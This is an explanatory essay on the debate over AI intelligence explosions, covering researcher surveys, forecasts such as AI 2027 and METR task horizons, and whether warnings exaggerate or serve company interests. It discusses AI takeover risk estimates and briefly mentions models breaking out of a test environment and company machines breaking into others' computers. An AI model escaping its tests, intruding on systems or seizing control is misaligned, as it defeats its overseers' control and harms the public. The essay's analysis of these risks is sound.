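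On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, joined the dispute. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could hardly keep control of unlimited self-improvement. He called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe.

Wang's warning is weaker evidence than Christiano's. Wang made his name by co-founding a company that labels data for AI developers, and he argued partly from a single mathematical result. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang reasoned that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than such a proof, so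 machines could soon automate it. Common Dreams notes that nobody had yet verified the proof. Even if it is correct, other mathematicians can check each step, and AI agents have so far done worst at the parts of research where answers are hard to check.

Wang's critics disagreed about whether he had exaggerated. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian agreed with most of what he wrote but complained that he had offered no remedy. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new leading models immediately and governments to negotiate a treaty with China. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected the premise. "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," she wrote, arguing that the danger came from the people who own the technology. So two academic scientists, neither of them a transhumanist, gave opposite replies to a technology executive's warning.

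### Transhumanists against one another

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expect machines to become vastly more intelligent than people, and both would like humans to live for centuries. But Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines and flourish, while Yudkowsky expects the machines to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

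Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and still hopes for a future in which people live far longer and better than they do now. This is one of his reasons for taking the danger seriously. He thinks extinction would kill several billion people and also prevent an enormous number of wonderful lives that people, or their successors, could otherwise have led. Someone who expects the future to be much like the present would see only the first of these losses.

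The accelerationists want AI companies to go faster. Their movement, effective accelerationism, began online in 2022. Its followers believe that the growth of intelligence and energy use is good in itself and that attempts to control it do more harm than good. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar case in a 2023 manifesto, arguing that slowing AI down causes deaths because better AI would save people from disease and accidents. Not all accelerationists are transhumanists, but many share the earlier Extropians' liking for markets and dislike of regulation.

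Hanson, from the same email list, expects gradual change. So we can infer fairly reliably that a transhumanist thinks radical change is possible, but not whether they expect an explosion, whether they think people would survive one, or what they want governments to do.

### Does the idea's history discredit it?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres think these quarrels hide a deeper agreement. They introduced the acronym TESCREAL in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means a modern movement that wants intelligence to spread through the universe. Rationalism means the online community that grew around Yudkowsky's writing, and effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do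 the most good.

Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements share members, donors and a vision of a perfected humanity inherited from twentieth-century eugenics. For example, the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres believe that this vision, rather than any public need, explains why companies are racing to build AGI, and that those who warn about AGI have helped to drive the race by insisting that AGI is important. They would rather companies built systems for well-defined purposes, such as reading X-rays, because they say a system can be tested only if people know what it is supposed to do, which rules out a system that is supposed to do everything.

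Their history is partly right. DeepMind did find early money through the Singularity Institute's conference, and Thorstad describes how the singularity hypothesis drew charitable giving away from global health and towards preventing AI disasters. But the label covers both Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, as well as effective altruists who give only to malaria charities and have no interest in machines, so it is of little use for predicting what anyone thinks about the danger.

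The usual reply is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics", but he also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which scientists of all political views still use. The equation for the returns to research effort would give the same answer no matter who wrote it. Turing's worry about machines taking control is also older than any of the seven movements' interest in AI.

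This reply is correct about arguments but less convincing about testimony. Most people can't judge the economics of AI research, so they ask what informed people believe. If ten of those people learned the argument from one another on the same email list, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of ten people who reached the conclusion separately. By this standard, Horvitz's and Barto's signatures are stronger evidence than those of longtermists. The engineering argument doesn't depend on the history. If nobody can properly test a general-purpose system, that is a reason to worry about building one, and Yudkowsky would readily agree.

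### Counting researchers

The warnings of a few famous people don't show what most AI researchers think. The largest attempt to find out is a survey by the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace has run it four times since 2016, as she explains in the group's *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, about 15 per cent of those invited.

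The survey asked when machines working without help would outperform people at every task. The combined forecast gave this a 50 per cent chance by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares that date with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. For the full automation of every occupation, the equivalent date was 2116. A machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so a coherent forecaster would not put the two dates 69 years apart. The gap suggests that researchers can know a lot about neural networks without having settled opinions about the automation of work.

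The question about extinction was "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species?" In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who received this wording gave a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. If eight people say 5 per cent and two say 60, for example, the median is 5 and the mean is 16. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

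When Grace's team asked researchers about very bad outcomes, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, DailyAI reports. Yet about two-thirds thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, and nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to something like extinction. This last group, about a third of the sample, doesn't fit a division between cheerful scientists and frightened believers.

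Few of the invited researchers replied, and the rest might have answered differently. People who are worried or excited about AI might be more likely to fill in a questionnaire about its future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. An audience at Harvard shows how much selection can matter. Before a public event about the existential risk from AI, they answered a nearly identical question, and their average was 50.5 per cent.

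| Who answered | What they were estimating | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | The same, with AI development "unimpeded" | median 40–60%, mean 50.5% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | Extinction | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within the next year | about 10% |

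People who give similar numbers in such a list can still disagree widely. Christiano's 10 per cent covers a single year, while Hinton's estimate has no such limit, so Christiano is much more alarmed about the immediate future, though people might survive the takeover he has in mind. Language models also give a figure of about 10 per cent when asked, but they learned from human writing, so their answers are not independent evidence.

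None of these questions is directly about an intelligence explosion. Thorstad rejects the singularity hypothesis but, citing the AI Impacts surveys and similar ones, fairly describes its supporters as a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers.

In a survey for AAAI's 2025 panel on the future of AI research, however, 76 per cent of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun's opinion of language models was therefore common among researchers, at least in early 2025. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and AAAI's members include many specialists in logic, planning and robotics, who have spent their careers on methods other than those companies are scaling up. They may see the weaknesses of language models more clearly than others, but they also have reasons to hope that those weaknesses will last.

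The AAAI result also doesn't contradict the warnings. A researcher can believe that AGI needs new ideas and still worry that machines will help find them by automating AI research.

### Laboratories and universities

A much smaller study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), looked at why researchers disagree. The researchers interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profit organisations. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

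That figure comes from a sample that may not be representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14 per cent agreed to take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and eight at conference workshops on related subjects. The other ten came through recommendations and personal contacts, some of them from a training programme in AI safety. Anyone who thought the subject a waste of time was unlikely to appear in the search, and less likely to accept an invitation. Field and colleagues did ask participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, and they don't claim to have measured a consensus.

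Not all participants predicted that AI progress would explode. The study defined automated AI research broadly, as systems that "meaningfully contribute" to building leading models. Eighteen people worried mainly that faster research would make every other danger from AI arrive sooner, and 17 feared that society would not be able to keep up. Twenty of the 25 ranked automating AI research among the worst risks, and 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 did both. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement.

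Views differed most sharply by workplace. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often said it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Company staff regularly discussed self-improvement, with their managers' encouragement. One doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem. Another said academics who raise it risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

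Each group explained why it thought the other was wrong. Someone who had worked inside an AI laboratory said that its staff have repeatedly seen arguments against further progress proved false. They also see models that the public doesn't. Academics replied that the field has a long record of broken promises and that criticism is their job. Sceptics in the study pointed out that the companies answer to investors, who like to hear of dramatic progress. People who already believe in such progress also tend to leave universities for the companies, which partly explains the difference between the two groups.

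All of this is plausible, but the sample is tiny. Field interpreted the transcripts alone and used Claude to sort people's positions for some of the counts. There is even less evidence for the remarks about other countries. A professor from China said that Chinese companies care about useful products and don't think much about an intelligence explosion, and several Europeans described similar doubts in their own countries. The interviews also predate most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, so some of the academics may since have changed their minds, as Christiano did.

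### Where people actually divide

Where people work predicts their opinions better than whether they are transhumanists, but there are exceptions. Hinton and Bengio are university professors, and LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta.

Scientists and transhumanists appear on both sides of the dispute, which is best described as one over what would happen once machines did most AI research. One group expects gains to speed up further gains faster than anything outside the computers can slow them down. The other expects scarce chips, slow experiments, hard problems and human institutions to keep progress near its usual pace. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Christiano belong to the first group, and Hinton, Bengio and Horvitz at least think its prediction is likely enough to plan for. LeCun, Thorstad, Narayanan and Kapoor belong to the second, as does Hanson on the whole.

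People can agree about the weaknesses of today's models and still end up on different sides. An OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in AI wrote in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that language models need far more data than people do to become competent, and that they learn only superficially after training. "The critics do have a point here," he conceded. He had expected language models to become an ordinary, limited technology, as earlier kinds of AI had. He no longer does, because he thinks inefficient learners could still become powerful enough to speed up the research that produces their successors.

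## When is it supposed to happen, and how have earlier predictions fared?

The oldest forecasts of superhuman machines failed, and so did several confident forecasts that machines would not soon gain certain abilities. By November 2026, some forecasters expected AI to take over AI research within about a year, while the median expert on another panel expected general intelligence in 2050. They differed partly because they were predicting different things.

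### The oldest dates

In 1965, three people misjudged the future of AI. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Herbert Simon, an American pioneer of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, by contrast, more or less claimed that AI had nearly reached the limit of its potential, as the researcher Stuart Armstrong recounts in a talk on AI predictions.

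Good's mistake is the most forgivable, since he called his prediction only "more probable than not". Simon had less excuse. In 1957 he had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for one to beat the champion in a match. In a review of past forecasts, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016) suggests that researchers of his generation were so hopeful because they believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, so whatever they learned from chess would apply to everything else. It suggests they also expected to find out within a few years how people think.

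Vinge predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, but acknowledged that enthusiasts had been saying the same thing for thirty years. To keep his own deadline from moving, he gave specific dates, 2005 to 2030, so his forecast could still come true. Kurzweil expects the Singularity in 2045. He also predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he has a good chance of winning his bet with Kapor on that prediction.

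### Always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Of the 257 predictions made since 1950 in their database, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the middle of any range. These dates were often fifty years apart. If expertise led people to the right answer, the experts should have agreed much more closely.

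In 34 of the 95 predictions, the machine was 16 to 25 years away. Simon's forecast fits this pattern, and so does Vinge's if we take the middle of his range. Such a date is close enough to make the subject seem important, but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala call this pattern weak evidence of a bias. They found no support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate how long the forecaster would live for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death.

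Armstrong and Sotala wrongly reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and both agreed with her. The cluster of predictions at 16 to 25 years away doesn't depend on telling experts from non-experts.

Published predictions are also a poor guide to what researchers believe, because someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away has little reason to write about it. The computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed his colleagues in the 1970s, and most of them thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, so the field as a whole was probably never as rash as Simon. Michie's survey covered far more people than the famous predictions of the time, yet Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted it as a single prediction.

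Armstrong and Sotala's explanation of why the dates are so unreliable has lasted better. Experts learn to predict well when they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody gets that kind of feedback about a machine that doesn't exist. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish steady work, which they call grind, from insight. An experienced manager can make a reasonable guess at how long a video game will take to develop, because most of the work is familiar, but nobody can say when a mathematician will have the idea that solves a famous problem. Anyone who forecasts from steady trends therefore has to show that steady work is enough. Researchers at AI companies and academics disagreed about this in Field and colleagues' interviews.

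### Sceptics who were overtaken

Sceptics' mistakes are harder to count, because a prediction of "not for a long time" rarely includes a date by which it can be checked. Turing's estimate that a computer would need at least a century to pass his test is an exception, and it was almost thirty years too long.

Some recent doubts about AI were soon out of date. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and that they were poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that they were now close to the best humans. AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in a summer contest on Metaculus, and models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. De Neufville works with a company that builds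 such systems, which gives him a reason to be enthusiastic, but the contest rankings don't depend on his opinion.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it also judged from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is good evidence about test scores, but weaker evidence that the same experts are wrong about when machines will be able to do whole jobs, since scores have often risen faster than usefulness.

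### How "AI 2027" has done

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has made its work unusually easy to check. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year. At the time, most of its authors considered 2027 or 2028 the most likely date. Their median dates were later, because the actual date could be decades later than the most likely one but only a few years earlier.

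*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, a year in the scenario takes about 18 months. By August the AI Futures Project had raised the figure to between 70 and 90 per cent. At 75 per cent, the scenario's automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028. The group defines an automated coder as an AI so good that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

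These percentages average very different results. The scenario correctly predicted that coding automation would dominate early 2026, and was roughly right that the best Chinese models would be six months behind (the gap was about seven). It wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by the middle of the year. The authors say their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen. In the February grading, the speed-up of AI research, which matters more to an intelligence explosion than anything else on the list, had reached only about 17 per cent of the predicted level. The authors chose the measures and graded the predictions themselves, and other ways of averaging gave results up to 84 per cent.

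METR's November report on Anthropic reversed the finding on that crucial measure. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from the report that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large had been under 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model. If METR's rough estimate is right, the group best known for predicting an early explosion had been too cautious.

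The group's predicted dates have moved both later and earlier. At the start of 2026, the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its leaders, for the automated coder was late 2029. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he had brought it forward to mid-2028 by April, partly because the group now thought the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. In November all the authors said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Eli Lifland's median for this milestone had been about 2030 until METR's report came out.

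Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks they may have moved too far, and puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent. He also asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and admit that their modelling may contain errors. The methods they tried mostly gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. But several of these methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so an error in either would tend to affect every method that uses it.

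### Forecasts of different events

| Forecaster, date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | median mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
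| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job | median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | The same | median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The two Metaculus dates are four years apart even though they come from much the same community. This is partly because the "first general AI system" must also be able to assemble a model car by controlling a robot, which has little to do with whether it can do AI research.

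*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a median date of 2050 for AGI, but that date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80), so the date by which AGI is more likely than not would be later. The definition is also demanding, because falling short in one profession is enough to delay AGI. For example, AI could write all the code at Anthropic and still not qualify because it was worse at family law than nine-tenths of family lawyers.

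Different definitions don't fully explain the differences between forecasts, however. Lifland and colleagues give roughly an even chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every mental task before 2028. Such AI would easily meet the institute's standard, so they do disagree with people who say 2047 or 2050. The institute surveyed its experts in April and May, before most of the evidence of faster research at Anthropic appeared, and a new survey would show how far their forecasts have moved since.

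The forecasts also assume different things about what people will do. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI companies went as fast as they technically could. Before that, some of its forecasters had allowed for government intervention and others hadn't. If a treaty halted training in January, the 2027 date would no longer apply, but that wouldn't show it was wrong.

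### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Many forecasts start from METR's 50 per cent time horizon, which was at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so a system with a horizon of a working year would need seven more doublings:

16 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2,048 hours

If the horizon doubles every four months, as recent estimates suggest, this takes 28 months, until July 2028. If it doubles every seven months, as METR found in its earlier data, this takes 49 months, until April 2030. On the slower trend, the horizon would be only 256 hours, or about six weeks of work, in July 2028.

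The starting point matters even more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeds at their own staff's work. He puts the 80 per cent horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible tasks and faulty tools. METR's 80 per cent horizon for Mythos Preview was about four hours.

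| Starting point | Doublings to a working year | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, METR's tests, March 2026 | 7 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| 16 minutes at 80% success, OpenAI's own work, October 2026 | 13 | early 2031 | spring 2034 |

Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled people on its tasks, while a specialist who already knew the code might be up to ten times faster. Naam argues that this can't explain the whole gap, because projections from benchmarks are 33 times higher than OpenAI's figure at the same success rate and 41 times higher than Google's. He thinks most of the rest comes from the messiness of real work. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. If so, even the bottom row of the table is too optimistic.

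Other tasks give the opposite impression. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the author expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 50 per cent reliability, some software tasks that take people years or even decades. These tasks need little original thought, and their results are easy and inexpensive to check. For 90 per cent reliability, the author expected a horizon of only hours or days. The measured horizon therefore depends heavily on the kind of task and the success rate required.

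Extrapolation has also underestimated progress before. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025. Doubling every seven months would have meant about seven hours by the following March, when METR found at least 16 hours. Later doublings could come even faster if AI increasingly speeds up its own development. But they will take longer if companies can't keep increasing their spending on chips at the same rate, or have already made the easy gains from reinforcement learning.

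The AI Futures Project no longer gives the horizon measure the most weight. Its members don't know what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, so even a perfect extrapolation wouldn't give a date. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the multiple minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and leads to about May 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which he regards as roughly the lowest plausible value, the same method gives the spring of 2030.

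### What a missed date would show

A missed date refutes the forecast that contained it and should lower our trust in the method behind it. It should lower our belief in the scenario itself only to the extent that the scenario implied that date. Suppose someone gives equal odds to a fast view, in which an intelligence explosion has an 80 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2030, and a slow view, in which the chance is 10 per cent. If 2030 ends without one, the probability of the fast view should drop from 50 to about 18 per cent. The slow view becomes more likely, and it still allows for an explosion in 2060.

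The failed predictions of Good and Simon are therefore weak evidence about whether machines could improve themselves. Simon underestimated how hard the problem was, and Good's argument about what would happen once someone solved it didn't depend on the year. But believers can't use this defence indefinitely, because someone who postpones the date by twenty years whenever it passes has stopped making predictions. The only way to test their view is to ask what should happen sooner if it is right.

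Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, roughly meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction at all, but considers it unlikely to come true and criticizes Anthropic for naming no intermediate steps. If the date passes without such a system, Anthropic will have been overconfident, and its next prediction should carry less weight.

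If machines took over nearly all AI research, companies kept supplying them with chips, and progress after several years was no faster than before, that would be strong evidence against an intelligence explosion. This would be true whether the machines took over the research in 2027 or in 2050.

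## Do the warnings exaggerate, distract or serve those who give them?

People who call warnings about the Singularity alarmist usually accuse those who give them of exaggerating, distracting the public from harm that AI already does, or serving their own interests. Some campaigners do exaggerate, but the most careful warnings don't. The best experiments so far suggest that the warnings don't distract people from present harm. AI companies do gain from some of what they say about the danger, but their motives can't show whether the danger is real.

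### Exaggeration

The paper on intelligence explosions that Hinton and Bengio signed is more cautious than most of the talk about it. Chan and colleagues write only that automated research "might soon trigger" an explosion. They say AI hasn't yet raised researchers' productivity enough to set one off, and that it might speed up safety research too. Their most confident claim is only that AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years.

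Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported these claims accurately for the technology site The Next Web, but the headline quotes only half of a sentence from the paper. The full sentence starts with "Once an intelligence explosion begins", so it describes a future emergency that may never come. Anyone who read only the headline could think the window was already closing.

Some people inside the companies go much further than the paper. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, says that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity", as Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*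 reports. Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, and the median in the largest survey of researchers was 5 per cent, so Scholz puts the risk far higher than most experts who have given a number. He could be right, but nobody has published evidence to justify his confidence.

Campaigners also misstate survey results. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey saw about a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all". The median answer to one version of the question was 10 per cent, but that version covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and people could survive disempowerment.

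Other warnings are closer to the evidence than they sound. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the race for superintelligence to Russian roulette in the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). One bullet in six chambers is a risk of about 17 per cent, near the top of Hinton's range and almost the same as the survey's mean.

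Critics exaggerate too. El Louadi describes *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book as claiming that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within ten years. That is too strong for *AI 2027*, which allowed that superintelligence might be decades away. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport responds to Anthropic employees who had said that their work might kill billions of people within a few years. He states flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence, but his certainty is no better supported than Scholz's.

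In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) considers how far a reasonable sceptic can doubt what he calls the superintelligence perspective. On this view, AI will soon automate AI research, quickly producing systems far better than people at nearly everything, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Williams doubts it, partly because it predicts the largest and fastest change in human history, and such claims are usually false. But he accepts that its proponents, whom he affectionately calls the "crazy AI people", have often predicted AI's abilities better than their critics. In a 2022 tournament, for example, forecasters with excellent records gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. He also reports that others have now independently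 verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still in doubt when Wang cited it.

Williams, himself a sceptic, concedes that he knows of no sceptical argument that settles the matter, so sceptics have to admit that the believers might be right. He also thinks the best sceptical arguments concern only speed and scale. Someone who expects machines to overtake people over fifty years agrees with Kokotajlo about the direction but expects slower change.

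The first point seems right. The second is true but is a smaller concession than it appears, because an intelligence explosion is fast by definition. If the sceptics are right about the pace, there will be no Singularity in the sense used here, but they would still have to worry about people gradually losing control.

### Distraction

AI systems already spread false information, make biased decisions about people and help governments watch their citizens. Critics of the extinction debate say it draws attention away from these harms towards ones that may never happen.

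Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present harms or praised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people were more concerned about problems such as bias, false information and lost jobs than about extinction.

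This is good evidence against the claim that one worry automatically drives out another. Emma Hoes is equally cautious in a press release from the University of Zurich, where both researchers work. But the experiments measured what people said shortly after reading a few headlines, so they can't show what years of such headlines would do.

They also can't show how lawmakers use their time or how governments spend their money. A survey respondent can be very worried about everything, but a parliamentary committee that uses an afternoon for a hearing on superintelligence can't use it for one on biased hiring software. WLRN reported that in September the US House of Representatives had one week left to pass any AI law before it broke for the elections. To test the claim about lawmakers, researchers would have to compare hearings, budgets and laws from before and after the extinction debate became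 prominent.

Some evidence suggests that warnings of extinction had too little effect to distract many people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk had not led to lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see how the danger relates to their own lives. Concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health.

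Their paper came out in November 2025, and the public mood has changed since. In a September 2026 poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, and by November campaigners were marching in London against extinction from AI. It is hard to say how much the warnings contributed, because the break-in at Hugging Face and worries about jobs and data centres could also explain the change.

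Some policies would help with both kinds of harm. An inspector inside an AI company could report a model that discriminates against job applicants as well as one that breaks out of its test environment. The two causes compete more directly when their advocates want different laws. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 covers child safety, electricity prices and copyright. If Congress passed only those measures, it would do little about an intelligence explosion.

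### Self-interest

A company that says its next product might take over the internet is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down while his company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A reputation for safety also helps sell software. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's focus on safety had won it business from large companies because the same work made its models more reliable.

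Rules can also protect established companies from competition. David Sacks, President Trump's former chief adviser on AI, said that Amodei's proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He meant that leading companies would help write rules that newer rivals couldn't afford to follow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made the same complaint about Amodei's second essay in November.

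The details of the proposals don't fit this theory very well. A company that wanted protection would normally ask for one weak national law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, instead quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly be free to go further than Congress, and that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from liability. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill, would also adjust its audits to a company's revenue and resources, which should spare most small firms. Le Pogam's complaint is more plausible for a company just below the top, which would face the same rules as Anthropic with far fewer lawyers.

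Better evidence of sincerity comes from people who gave warnings despite losing money or expecting to lose it. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, left before his shares had vested, according to NDTV. In 2024 Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep his shares. Neither man seems likely to have expected to profit.

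Companies have also made sacrifices. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead to do what it thought right. In November the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and stopped releasing new frontier (most advanced) models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models since mid-October.

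These sacrifices are weaker evidence than the resignations. OpenAI's pause followed embarrassing failures, and any company might stop a product line after its machines broke into someone else's computers. Sacks says that AI companies would face enormous lawsuits if their products made a damaging cyberattack possible, so caution may be cheaper. Governments forced some other delays. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay GPT-5.6 after officials raised similar concerns. Investors also didn't punish Anthropic for its restraint in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that its shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading when it announced the delay, though possibly for other reasons.

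A warning can be true even if its motive is completely selfish, but it should be checked with people who have nothing to gain from it. Horvitz's employer invests heavily in AI, but Hinton and Barto are retired academics, and METR took no payment for its work on Anthropic. Reassurances need the same check. Jensen Huang, who calls the risks overblown, runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed.

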